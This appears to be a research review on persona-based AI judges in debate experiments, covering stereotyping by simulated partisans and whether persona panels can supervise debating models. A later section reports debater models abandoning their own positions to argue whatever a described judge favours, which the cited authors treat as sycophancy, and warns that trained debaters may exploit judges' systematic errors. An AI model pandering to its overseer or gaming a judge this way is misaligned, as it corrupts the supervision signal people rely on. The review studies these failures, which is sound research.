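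The errors also went in both directions. Copies of right-wing candidates were to the left of the originals, while copies of left-wing and centrist candidates were to the right. Each group had only six candidates, but if the pattern holds, even a trained stand-in for someone with strong opinions will tend to be too moderate.

### Why the two debate studies disagree

The two debate studies seem to show opposite effects of a persona. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, personas made GPT-4o more accurate than people. In the study by Carro and colleagues, assigned beliefs lowered every large model to roughly human accuracy. Both studies used GPT-4o as a judge, so the choice of judge model can't fully explain the difference.

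| Accuracy after debate | COVID-19 claims | Technology claims |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70.1% | 57.6% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4o, with persona or assigned belief | 77.3% to 78.5% | 60.9% |

Carro and colleagues suggest that the difference may reflect how strongly the assigned belief overrides the model's knowledge. A simple calculation makes this more precise. Suppose that the belief decides a share *w* of the verdicts and that the model decides the rest as it would without a persona, with accuracy *k*. Accuracy is then

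*w* + (1 − *w*) × *k* with a true belief, and (1 − *w*) × *k* with a false one.

Subtracting the second from the first gives *w*. On the technology claims, GPT-4o was right after the debate 94.9% of the time with a true belief and 26.8% with a false one, so *w* is about 68%. That makes *k* about 84%, almost exactly GPT-4o's score without a belief. It behaved as if the belief decided two-thirds of its verdicts and its ordinary judgment decided the rest. The calculation fits Claude Sonnet 4 less well, because it gives a *k* of 55%, while the model scored 79% without a belief.

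Half of the judges had a true belief and half had a false one. If they had always ruled according to that belief, their average accuracy would have been exactly 50%, regardless of the model's knowledge. The design therefore partly explains why their accuracy was close to that of humans.

The override explanation can account for why a sceptic's beliefs did no harm, but not for why accuracy rose. If the COVID-19 personas had no influence at all, the judges should have scored the same as plain GPT-4o, 69.8%. The rise may instead be due to the rule about verified evidence.

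The choice of claims may also matter more than how strongly the model's own view overrides the persona. Before the debates, people with true general beliefs were 42 points more accurate than people with false ones on the technology questions, but mainstream judges were only 2 points more accurate than sceptics on the COVID-19 claims. A model could therefore follow a sceptic's persona perfectly and still lose almost no accuracy on those claims.

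The instructions also differed, with one prompt ruling out general knowledge and the other calling for objectivity. Only the COVID-19 debaters took questions from the judge. The claims and the instructions seem to be the most likely causes, but the studies differ in too many ways to separate the causes.

An experiment could test whether the instructions or the claims are the main cause of the override by having GPT-4o judge a fixed set of transcripts under twelve conditions. These would combine the two sets of claims, the two kinds of instruction, and three belief conditions: no belief, a relevant true belief, or a relevant false belief. If the instructions control the override, results with true and false beliefs should differ greatly when the prompt rules out general knowledge and only slightly when it asks for objectivity. If the claims are the main cause, relevant beliefs should produce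 a large gap on both sets of claims under either instruction.

Measuring how much the model's knowledge affects its judgments would require a third set of claims, about findings published after its training data ends. On those, only the arguments could correct a false belief. If judges corrected, for example, 26% of their wrong answers on familiar facts but 10% on new ones of similar difficulty, the 16-point difference would be a rough estimate of what the model's knowledge contributed. People could judge the same debates about new findings, and neither they nor the model would be likely to have seen the answers before.

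## Do persona judges turn groups into stereotypes?

Persona judges often turn groups into stereotypes, most clearly when the persona names a political party. In recent tests on survey questions, simulated Democrats and Republicans were 1.4 to 2.2 times as far apart as real ones, and the members of each simulated party were too alike. In other tests, the simulated groups were too close together. Nearly all of this evidence comes from survey answers and written opinions, so it's uncertain how much carries over to verdicts after a debate.

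### Right about the majority, wrong about the group

A model can exaggerate the gap between two groups, flatten the variety within each of them, or describe a group as outsiders see it. Ordinary checks can miss exaggeration and flattening. Suppose, for example, that 100 sceptics and 100 non-sceptics judge a claim, and a model bases its answers only on group labels.

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
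| Sceptics who accept the claim | 35 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Non-sceptics who accept it | 60 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Gap between the groups | 25 points | 100 points |
| Everyone who accepts it | 47.5% | 50% |

The model gets each group's majority verdict right, and its overall share is off by 2.5 points. But it quadruples the gap between the groups, and it misjudges 35% of the sceptics and 40% of the non-sceptics. Group membership explains about 6% of the variation in the people's verdicts and all of the variation in the model's.

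If the label is the only information available, giving everyone in a group the majority answer is also the best way to match individuals. The model matches 65 sceptics and 60 non-sceptics. A model that reproduced both shares by accepting the claim for a random 35 sceptics and 60 non-sceptics would match only about 54 sceptics and 52 non-sceptics. So a researcher who tunes persona judges to agree with as many individuals as possible may push them towards stereotypes.

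On a single yes-or-no claim, exaggerating the gap between groups and flattening the variety within them tend to happen together, because a group is unanimous only when 0% or 100% of its members accept the claim. On a rating scale, a model could give every sceptic the sceptics' true average, which would keep the gap accurate but remove the variety. Across ten claims, a model could also remove variety by having the same 35 sceptics accept every claim, when real sceptics would probably differ on which ones they accept.

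Outsider portrayal occurs when the model reproduces outsiders' picture of a group instead of the group's own. If non-sceptics imagine that only 10 sceptics in 100 would accept the claim, the model may produce that same rate. It may also get the rate right but give the reasons that opponents attribute to sceptics, and counting verdicts would not reveal this.

### How training text and prompts produce stereotypes

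Exaggeration may begin with what people write about groups. A trait can seem typical of a group because it is more common there than elsewhere, even if most members lack it. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, give the example of red hair, which about 10% of people of Irish descent have, compared with under 2% of people worldwide. They measured the same tendency in politics with this formula:

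predicted average = *own* + *γ* × (*own* − *other*)

Here *own* is the group's real average answer and *other* is the rival group's. When *γ* is above zero, the prediction is further from the rival's average than the group's real answer is. On ten questions from an American election survey, *γ* for Republicans averaged 0.44 when people made the predictions and between 0.59 and 1.66 when six models from 2024 or earlier made them. Applied to both groups in the example, a *γ* of 0.44 would turn 35 and 60 into 24 and 71, and GPT-4's *γ* of 0.89 would turn them into 13 and 82.

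Part of this overshoot may come from the question rather than from stereotyping. Survey respondents placed themselves on a scale, while the models placed "the Democratic Party" or "the Republican Party", and a party can be more extreme than its voters. But people who made predictions for the same question as the models overshot less.

A similar process might explain why simulated people's answers in the misinformation surveys followed their stated attitudes so closely and didn't reflect their personal networks. Writers often connect distrust of science with belief in false claims, but they rarely mention who believers talk to.

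Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, attribute flattening to the training objective, which rewards a model for producing likely text. I doubt this is the main cause. The usual objective, cross-entropy, is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as it occurs in the text, so a model that minimised it perfectly would keep the variety. Later training as an assistant, which favours one kind of answer over others, seems a likelier cause. Wang and colleagues also suspect that this training explains why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave especially uniform answers.

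Their explanation for why models portray groups as outsiders see them is more convincing. Online text rarely identifies its author, and when it does name a group, the author is often an outsider writing about that group. For example, people who distrust vaccines presumably write the word "anti-vaxxer" much less often than their opponents do.

The prompt can make this worse. If it names only one trait, nothing else distinguishes the personas, and mentioning the trait suggests that it should affect the answer. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested this with abstract art and inkblots, which have no established political meaning. They asked 300 people what the pictures brought to mind, and another 300 what Republicans or Democrats would say. They gave GPT-4o mini both tasks, then used a classifier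 to predict the party from the words alone.

| Who answered | Own response, or response as a party member | Prediction about party members |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49% identified correctly | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 90% |

Real Republicans and Democrats gave indistinguishable answers about inkblots, and so did the model when its prompt began "You are a" followed by the party. The model stereotyped the parties only when the prompt asked for a prediction about the group, and the stereotype had almost no basis in real differences. A persona judge's prompt should therefore address the judge as a person instead of asking how "a typical sceptic" would rule. But this wording won't always be enough, because the parties have well-known positions on policy questions and none on inkblots.

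The cue used to signal a persona's group also affects the model's answers. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared how personas shifted those answers. The shifts for Black and White personas correlated at about 0.98 when the prompt signalled race in the same way, but the shifts for personas of the same race correlated at only about 0.66 when the cues differed, such as a name and an explicit label. A researcher could easily mistake the effect of the cue for the effect of the group.

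### Simulated partisans in current models

Bang, Kim and Min (2026) measured both exaggeration and flattening in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, the most recent paper to do so. They gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real American respondents and compared the models' answers with the respondents' answers. The table covers the only survey that all three models answered, which was about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. Each figure is a multiple of the human value, so 1 is a perfect match.

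| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the parties | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of answers within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation that party explains | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |

Two samples of real people differed by at most about 20% on any of these measures. The models' errors were much larger, and Qwen and Gemma made the same kinds of errors on two other surveys. A simulated person's party therefore reveals far more about their views than it should, including on subjects where real members of the same party disagree.

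GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the three models, had the largest errors, so greater capability has not solved the problem. But it answered all of a persona's questions in a single reply, which may have made its answers more consistent, whereas the researchers read the other models' answers one question at a time. A judge that rules on one claim per session might be less rigid.

*Population Fidelity* (2026) mostly found the opposite. Its tests included six open models and GPT-5.6 Terra, and the simulated groups differed less than the real ones in 43 of 52 combinations of model, question and method. This was true of every combination for happiness and political ideology, and exaggeration appeared only for religious attendance and trust in other people. The models had to predict ideology in these tests, whereas Bang and colleagues stated it in the persona. Models may overstate the differences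 associated with party labels and understate those associated with less political traits. If so, personas with party labels, which are the most useful for research on contested claims, are also the most prone to exaggeration.

Partisan personas may also react more strongly against opposing values than in favour of their own. In *I Am Not Them*, Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024) told ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama 2 to adopt personas that strongly favoured either individualism or collectivism. The personas lowered agreement with the opposing values about three times as much as they raised agreement with their own, and they made answers less varied. A repeat with Democratic and Republican personas gave similar results. A judge with such a persona might penalise the other side's argument in a debate more than it rewards its own side's, but the researchers used only questionnaires.

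### A higher score can mean a stronger stereotype

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found something close to the invented example in real data. Seven models answered 55 questions from the World Values Survey, first with no information and then with the age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status of each of 1,000 respondents. For five models, the profile raised the correlation between the model's answers and the person's own. GPT-5.1's correlation rose from 0.584 to 0.613.

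The researchers then checked how often the model's answers were closer to the middle of a person's demographic group than the person's own answers were. The figure was about 50% when they compared real members of a group with each other. It was 81% for GPT-5.1 with profiles and 83% for Qwen2.5-72B, which had the highest correlation.

A sensible guess from limited information should fall near the middle, so a high rate doesn't prove that a model reasons badly. But it does mean a panel of such personas will contain too few of the unusual people a debate experiment most needs.

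When the models inferred the same traits from a long conversation instead of reading them in a list, their answers moved less towards the group's middle, and GPT-5.1's rate fell to 32%. Zhong and colleagues treat this as a partial recovery of individuality, but GPT-5.1's answers came no closer to the actual person's. Their correlation with that person's answers fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, which is below GPT-5.1's score with no information.

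### Describing a group from outside

Wang and colleagues compared models' answers with those of both group members and outsiders imitating them, which most simulation research does not do. They recruited 3,200 people and covered 16 identities, including race, gender, age and disability. Members of a group answered open questions as themselves, and people outside the group answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers then told four models from 2023 to answer from each identity's perspective, 100 times per identity. They used six measures of similarity to see whether each model's answers were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations.

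Each identity had 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models) on the question of what life is like for the group in America. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. White Americans seldom mention their own race, which may be why text that does mention it misleads a model. On political questions, the result mostly disappeared for White people (15 of 48 comparisons) but persisted for non-binary people (32) and people with impaired vision (27).

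For example, when a model answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer opened with regret that it could not "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border". A blind person would more likely talk about immigration itself than about blindness, which a sighted person might think of first when imagining a blind person's politics.

Flattening was even more widespread, with nearly every model giving less varied answers than people did for nearly every identity. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically fell into only three across 100 attempts.

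Outsider portrayal hardly appeared when models judged whether a message was toxic or rewrote it in a more positive light. Those tasks are closer to a persona judge's verdict than an open question is, so the fault may affect verdicts less than it affects the questions a judge asks and the reasons it writes. None of the 16 identities was a political party or a set of beliefs. Evidence that models play partisans as their opponents imagine them comes mainly from work on life-story personas. The problem also extends beyond the United States. UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* describes a 2026 study in which models stereotyped the moral values of non-Western populations.

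### From caricature to racial disparities

Researchers were measuring such distortions by 2023. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, defined a caricature as text that both sets a persona apart and exaggerates what is distinctive about it. They had GPT-4 write online comments as 15 kinds of people on a range of topics, with 100 comments for each combination, and measured caricature in two steps:

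1. A classifier tried to tell the persona's comments from those of an unspecified "person" on the same topic. If it couldn't, there was no caricature.
2. A second measure placed each comment on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0 meant that it read like anyone's comment on the topic, and 1 meant that it read like the persona's comment on no topic in particular.

Non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas scored highest for caricature. Caricature was worst on broad, uncontroversial topics such as health and weaker on specific ones, which is mildly encouraging for debates about specific claims. But the method doesn't compare personas with real people, so it can't measure how distinctively real conservatives, for example, may write.

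*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) showed that a persona can change how well a model reasons as well as what it favours. The study gave models 19 personas and 24 sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. With GPT-3.5, 80% of the personas did significantly worse than a plain "human" persona on at least one set. A physically disabled persona scored 33% lower on average than an able-bodied one, and in 58% of its errors the model declined to answer, often citing the disability. GPT-4 Turbo showed such drops for 42% of personas. Instructions not to stereotype barely helped.

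In debate research, a persona judge may therefore miss a good argument because the persona has made it worse at following arguments, which would look the same as stubbornness. Persona judges don't always do worse, as the COVID-19 debates showed. A simple precaution is to give each persona some neutral reasoning problems and check that its score matches the plain judge's.

Later models still respond differently to demographic labels. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) asked GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano to react to 300 false and 300 true headlines. The models played 12 personas that combined three races, two genders and two ages. They rated six feelings, including anger, fear and confidence, with and without a label stating whether the headline was true.

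In 82 of the 84 statistically significant differences between Black and White personas, the Black persona had the more negative feeling. The odds of a more positive rating for a Black persona were typically about 0.6 times those for a White one, both on headlines about race, immigration or policing and on other headlines. If the models were simulating concern about racism, the difference should have been concentrated in the first group, so the result suggests a general association between the label "Black" and negative emotion.

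Telling GPT-5.4 mini that a headline was false widened the gap in confidence between White and Black personas from 0.14 to 0.59 points on a scale from 0 to 2. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the same information narrowed or reversed the gap.

AlDahoul and colleagues had no human participants, so their results can't show how far the models depart from real people's reactions. They also measured simulated feelings, not verdicts, but debate judges report their confidence as well as a verdict. If the same pattern affects reported confidence, a panel that weights verdicts by confidence would give its Black members less weight for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

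### Variety without randomness

Making the model's answers more random is a poor remedy for flattening. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's randomness setting until the text became nonsense, and its answers were still less varied than people's on three of four measures.

Bang and colleagues also found that, with remedies of this kind, simulated people on Qwen switched sides more often than real people did. People who answered their survey twice, ten days apart, moved to the other side of an issue 8.1% of the time. With extra randomness, instructions to avoid stereotypes, or added backstories, the simulated people did so 15% to 18% of the time between two independent answers. A researcher running a debate experiment would count these switches as belief reversals, even though the argument hadn't caused them. Running each persona judge twice without a debate would show how many reversals to expect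 from randomness alone.

Their alternative gives each persona lasting differences from its party. It sets how interested each persona is in politics and how important six values are to it. Personas with less interest in politics also receive specific departures from the party line, such as being somewhat more conservative than fellow Democrats on climate. The method then makes each persona's answers more consistent and adjusts the totals to match survey results for each party. With Qwen, simulated people switched sides 7.4% of the time, and their answers on unrelated issues were only 1.1 times as correlated as those of real people.

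This makes the simulated group more realistic but doesn't make the copy of any individual more accurate, because the method draws the departures at random. For example, it could supply a realistic panel of 100 sceptics without being able to predict one real sceptic's verdict. The method also needs survey results for the population it imitates.

To counter outsider portrayal, Wang and colleagues replaced labels with names, such as "Darnell Pierre" instead of "a Black man". This often brought answers closer to those of Black participants, but less so for White participants. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) later found that names and an interview format reduced disparities between groups in written answers from two OLMo-2 models, with mixed results elsewhere. But in the comparison of demographic cues, answers under Black and White names were almost identical, with a correlation of about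 0.99, so names may avoid stereotypes partly because they have little effect on the model's answers.

Some projects don't need demographic labels. When the aim was only to collect a wide range of reactions, Wang and colleagues got at least as much variety from random character sketches as from labels for race, gender or age. A team that wants many different objections to a debater's argument could use random sketches too.

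### Tuning a debate on caricatured sceptics

Suppose the claim in the opening example is true and a developer wants the debate protocol that leaves the most sceptics with the right answer. Protocol A corrects 50% of the judges who start out wrong but misleads 40% of those who start out right. Protocol B corrects 40% and misleads 10%.

| | Caricatured sceptics | Real sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the debate | 0 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
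| Right after protocol A | 50 | 53.5 |
| Right after protocol B | 40 | 57.5 |

The developer would choose A, which is worse for real sceptics. The developer can't use the caricatures to measure how often a protocol misleads people, because none of them starts out right. Real sceptics in the COVID-19 study started out right about most claims, so the simulation could easily leave out the majority of them.

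Flattening causes a different problem when developers train debaters against persona judges. If every simulated sceptic objects for the same reason, one rebuttal can persuade them all, and training doesn't reward the debater for learning others. Real vaccine sceptics might reject the same claim because they distrust drug companies, had a bad reaction or misread a statistic. The trained debater would answer an objection that many of them don't have.

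Simulated people can also overreact to presentation. Bang and colleagues used personas to repeat an experiment in which news stories on crime, terrorism, health care or the economy slightly changed people's views on federal spending. The average effect on the relevant topic was 0.10 standard deviations among people and 0.64 among ordinary personas on Qwen. Their improved personas still overreacted, at 0.39 to 0.48. The models were much better at predicting which topics people would change their views on than how large the changes would be. A developer could therefore use them to choose which wordings to test on people, but shouldn't rely on the size of the simulated effect.

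### Who speaks for the sceptics?

Stereotyped judges can also mislead people outside the experiment. A report that "conservatives found the debate persuasive" reads as a fact about conservatives, even if every judge was a model. Bang and colleagues warn against presenting simulated answers as public opinion. In their results, the simulated parties disagree more than the real ones, so publishing the simulated views could make a country seem more divided than it is.

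Wang and colleagues object to using models as stand-ins for people, even when the imitation is accurate. Their examples come mainly from disability. Relatives and carers who spoke for autistic people often called for medical treatment, while many autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma. Researchers have also blindfolded sighted people instead of asking blind people. In both cases, the people concerned lost their say in decisions about them, and a more accurate imitation would not have restored it.

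The objection is stronger for some questions than for others. Wang and colleagues consider replacement most serious for questions that only a member of the group can answer, such as what it is like to be a woman in America. Whether cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones doesn't depend on who is judging, so a model that gets the answer wrong doesn't replace anyone's testimony. But only sceptics can say whether they consider a debate fair or would accept its result, and a simulated answer can't show that they consented to anything.

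Wang and colleagues accept that simulations can supplement people, for instance in pilot studies or where the material would distress participants. The risk is that researchers stop after the simulated pilot, because simulations are cheap and asking people starts to look like an avoidable expense.

### Crude personas as stress tests

A developer might reply that a caricature is good enough for a stress test, because a debate protocol that works on an exaggerated sceptic should also work on a milder one. Engineers similarly test bridges with loads heavier than normal traffic.

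This holds only if the exaggeration makes the test harder, and the same persona can make one test harder and another easier. For example, the large models with false beliefs in the technology debates would be a demanding test of whether a protocol corrects mistakes, but they gave up right answers so readily that they would exaggerate its tendency to mislead. A panel of identical sceptics is an easy test of whether a debater can handle varied objections, however stubborn each sceptic is.

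The reply is stronger when developers want to find failures than when they want to certify success. If a debater persuades a caricatured conservative with a false appeal to party loyalty, the developer learns that the debater will use such an appeal, which is worth knowing even if no real conservative would fall for it. The developer still can't tell from the persona whether the appeal works on people, or on how many. If the caricature resists the appeal, the developer learns less, because real conservatives with other reasons for their views may be vulnerable in ways that the simulated one isn't.

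## Can persona judges supervise debating models?

There is little evidence so far that persona judges can supervise debating models well. When debaters know what kind of person is judging, they often argue for that person's side instead of their own. Judges that run on the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more of them. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, majority votes by three people became much more accurate after a debate, but neither voting nor discussion significantly improved panels of persona judges that ran on a single model.

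### Debaters pick the judge's side

Most debate experiments assign each debater a side. A developer could instead let a debater choose, hoping it will argue for what it believes. An earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), tested how a description of the judge affects that choice.

The questions had no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The researchers asked four models each question five times and treated each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model's answer changed, which left 145 of the original 300. The researchers acknowledge that consistency is a fairly weak test of belief.

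They then described a judge who would probably disagree with the model. In one example, the model put professional duty above retribution, so the judge was a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. The model read the description and chose which position to defend.

When given a description of the judge, all four models frequently abandoned their own position for the one the judge would favour. They rarely did so without the description, and the difference was significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where they had no opponent, while GPT-4o and o3 switched more often in debate.

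Carro and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy. But the prompt told the models their goal was to convince the judge, and defending what the judge already thinks is an obvious way to do that. The models may have kept their own views and chosen a side in order to win. Either way, a supervisor can't treat the side a debater chooses as a sign of what it believes.

However, only the debaters read the vindictive judge's persona. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which gave the verdicts, had no persona and was instructed to stay objective. The study therefore shows how debaters respond to a persona, but not whether pandering to a persona judge works. In the COVID-19 debates, where the sides were fixed, accuracy differed by only 1.2 points between hidden and known personas.

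### More persuasive, but not better argued

The models also had to argue both for and against their own beliefs. The researchers compared their persuasiveness with Elo ratings, a system from chess. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁) / 400))

In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, o3 had the highest rating (110.7) and Gemini 2.0 Flash the lowest (−88.3). Those ratings predict that o3 would beat Gemini 76% of the time, and it won 80%. Every model had a higher rating when it argued for what it believed.

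Carro and colleagues take this result as support for the premise of debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The judge's own opinions could also explain the result. Each question received 24 verdicts, and on average 84.5% of them favoured the same position, whoever was arguing for it. Coin flips would give about 58%. If Haiku shared the debaters' beliefs, as seems likely on a question such as whether to accept a bribe, a debater defending its own belief was also defending the judge's. The researchers suspect that the judge's beliefs mattered a great deal, but they didn't measure them. Looking only at questions where Haiku disagreed with the debater would show whether believing a position makes a model better at defending it.

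Ratings of individual arguments gave the opposite result. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against it. It more often rated the argument against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The rater's own opinion probably doesn't explain this, since a rater that shared the models' beliefs should have preferred the arguments for them. The researchers note that lying takes people more effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, but are unsure whether this applies to AI.

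Speaking order also affected who won. When debaters took turns, the second speaker won far more often than chance in five of the six pairings of models. The small open judges in the group's later study favoured the first speaker instead, so a developer can't assume the bias always favours the same speaker. Swapping the order of the arguments is a good check when debaters write simultaneously, but it doesn't work when they take turns, because the second speaker replies to the first.

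### What the verdicts would reward

If a developer trained debaters on the verdicts of persona judges, a debater that could choose its side would learn to pick the one that suits the persona. Rewarding wins could also conflict with rewarding argument quality, since the winning arguments tended to match the model's beliefs and the highly rated ones tended to contradict them.

Assigning sides and hiding the persona would make pandering harder, but the judges' beliefs would still affect who wins. In the technology debates, Claude Sonnet 4 mostly ruled for the side that fitted its assigned belief. With equal numbers of true and false beliefs among the judges, the honest debater won only 50.8% of debates, so being right would have given it almost no advantage. With human judges, it won 57.6%, which is still a noisy signal, but the margin above 50% is about ten times as large.

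Mixing personas in equal numbers balances the reward but does not make it informative. Debaters may also learn to exploit systematic errors in a judge's verdicts, a risk Carro and colleagues emphasise in their 2026 study.

### Ideology and personality had the largest effects

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of persona traits: age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. The researchers combined these into 500 personas and gave them to four models. The personas rated who was to blame in 131 personal disputes from a Reddit forum, on a scale of 1 (the poster was to blame) to 5 (the others were). Pairs that disagreed then argued for up to five rounds, updating their ratings as they argued. Each agent was both an advocate and the one to be persuaded, since there was no separate judge.

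Ideology and personality had the strongest effects on the first ratings and the outcomes. Authoritarian-right personas blamed the author most, and libertarian-left personas least. Authoritarian personas also reached agreement less often than libertarian ones. Personas low in openness or agreeableness were less likely to reach agreement, and when they did, the agreed answer was more often their own original one. Social class had no significant effect on the first ratings.

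A developer could therefore change how often a panel agrees by changing its personas' politics or personalities. But more agreement isn't necessarily better. The researchers chose disputes that had divided human raters, so there was no correct answer to agree on. They also had no human debates for comparison, only general findings from psychology.

The models' own views affected the judgments here too. In three of the four models, every group of personas blamed the author more on average than the human raters did, so even a panel balanced by age, country and ideology would still have been harsher on the author.

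### When three people vote

In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. After collecting the data, they put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes, so the members of a group never met. The majority was right in 31 groups before the debate (43.1%) and in 45 afterwards (62.5%). When each vote counted in proportion to the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Both gains were statistically significant.

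Part of the 19-point gain comes from the arithmetic of voting. If three judges are each right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

This is higher than *p* when *p* is above one half and lower when it is below. Among all 324 people who judged the question they had read a debate about, individual accuracy was 48.5% before the debate and 58.6% after it. The formula gives group accuracies of 47.8% and 62.8%. Voting therefore makes the gain look larger, partly because it lowers accuracy before the debate.

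A supervisor should care more about the final accuracy. The groups were right 62.5% of the time, about four points more than the average person, but with only 72 groups the margin of error is about 11 points. Voting probably helped, but we can't tell from the experiment by how much. Groups in which most people had a false general belief were still wrong more than half the time, although their accuracy rose from 19.4% to 41.7%.

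Discussion didn't help the way voting did. In another condition, 127 people read a debate, gave a verdict and then discussed it in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Another 105 people each had the discussion with two AI personas that argued for opposite sides. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

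### When persona judges vote

The model panels had three or seven judges. Judges with a true belief had a majority of one in half of the panels, and judges with a false belief had a majority of one in the other half. The judges in same-model panels were all Claude Sonnet 4 and differed only in their assigned beliefs. The judges in mixed panels were drawn from five models and also had assigned demographic traits. The judges shared their main points, replied to each other and then gave a final verdict.

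| Panel and procedure | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, 3 judges, vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | |
| Same model, 7 judges, vote | 52.5% | 56.3% | |
| Same model, 3 judges, weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | |
| Same model, 7 judges, weighted vote | 63.1% | 62.1% | |
| Same model, 3 judges, discussion | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Same model, 7 judges, discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
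| Same model, 3 judges, forced consensus | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Mixed, 3 judges, discussion | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Mixed, 7 judges, discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The rows for votes and forced consensus are based on panel decisions, and the others are based on individual judges' verdicts. None of the votes improved significantly after the debate. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven didn't significantly change final accuracy either.

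As with single judges, the equal split of true and false beliefs keeps most of the same-model figures close to 50%, so the experiment can't show how a panel would do if its members' beliefs were more often true. After the debate, three-judge votes were right 95.5% of the time when most judges had a true belief and 12.1% when most had a false one. Voting therefore rarely corrected a false belief that most of the panel shared.

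Forced consensus was the only procedure that significantly lowered accuracy, from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0% after the discussion. Nearly all of the drop was in panels where the majority had the right answer, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. The researchers counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree, which happened in 4.1% of panels, or about 16 of 386. Since 24 panels went from right to wrong, as many as two-thirds of those may have been failures to agree rather than cases where a mistaken judge persuaded the other two. A failure to agree is less serious than a unanimous wrong verdict because a developer could pass the undecided case to a person.

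Judges also tended to give in to the majority. In same-model panels of three, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer in 25.1% of discussions, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the rates were 53.8% and 5.1%. Minority judges were no less likely to switch when they were right. If anything, judges with a true belief gave up correct answers slightly more often than judges with a false belief accepted them, though that difference wasn't significant in three-judge panels.

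### Why judges on one model make the same mistakes

A panel can only correct errors that its members don't share. If each judge is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority verdict of a three-judge panel is right 78.4% of the time, and that of a seven-judge panel 87.4%. If the judges always give the same verdict, a panel of any size is right 70% of the time. Real panels fall in between. The middle row of the table is for a panel whose judges all give the same verdict on a random half of the claims and judge the rest independently.

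| How the judges err | 1 judge | 3 judges | 7 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 70% | 78.4% | 87.4% |
| As one judge on half the claims | 70% | 74.2% | 78.7% |
| Always as one judge | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Personas on the same model share everything it learned in training. If the model has a statistic wrong, it will probably accept that statistic whether it is playing a nurse from Ohio or a farmer from Texas. Assigned beliefs can add another shared error, because judges given the same false belief lean towards the same wrong answers.

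Researchers often express the overlap as an effective number of judges. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel carries about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.39, this can never exceed 2.6, no matter how many judges a developer adds.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that correlation among nine models from seven families on one set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. By the same measure, human annotators were equivalent to 5.8 independent judges. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) similarly reports an average error correlation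 of 0.77 among three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. These differences may partly explain why voting looked more useful for people than for model panels.

These studies compared different models, and the evidence is mixed on whether judges on a single model overlap even more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) built ten judges from five open models by prompting each model in two styles, one asking for a direct choice and the other for separate ratings. The ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Two judges on the same model shared fewer errors than judges on different models on one dataset, but more on another. Neither style was a persona, so these results are only a rough guide to what a persona would do.

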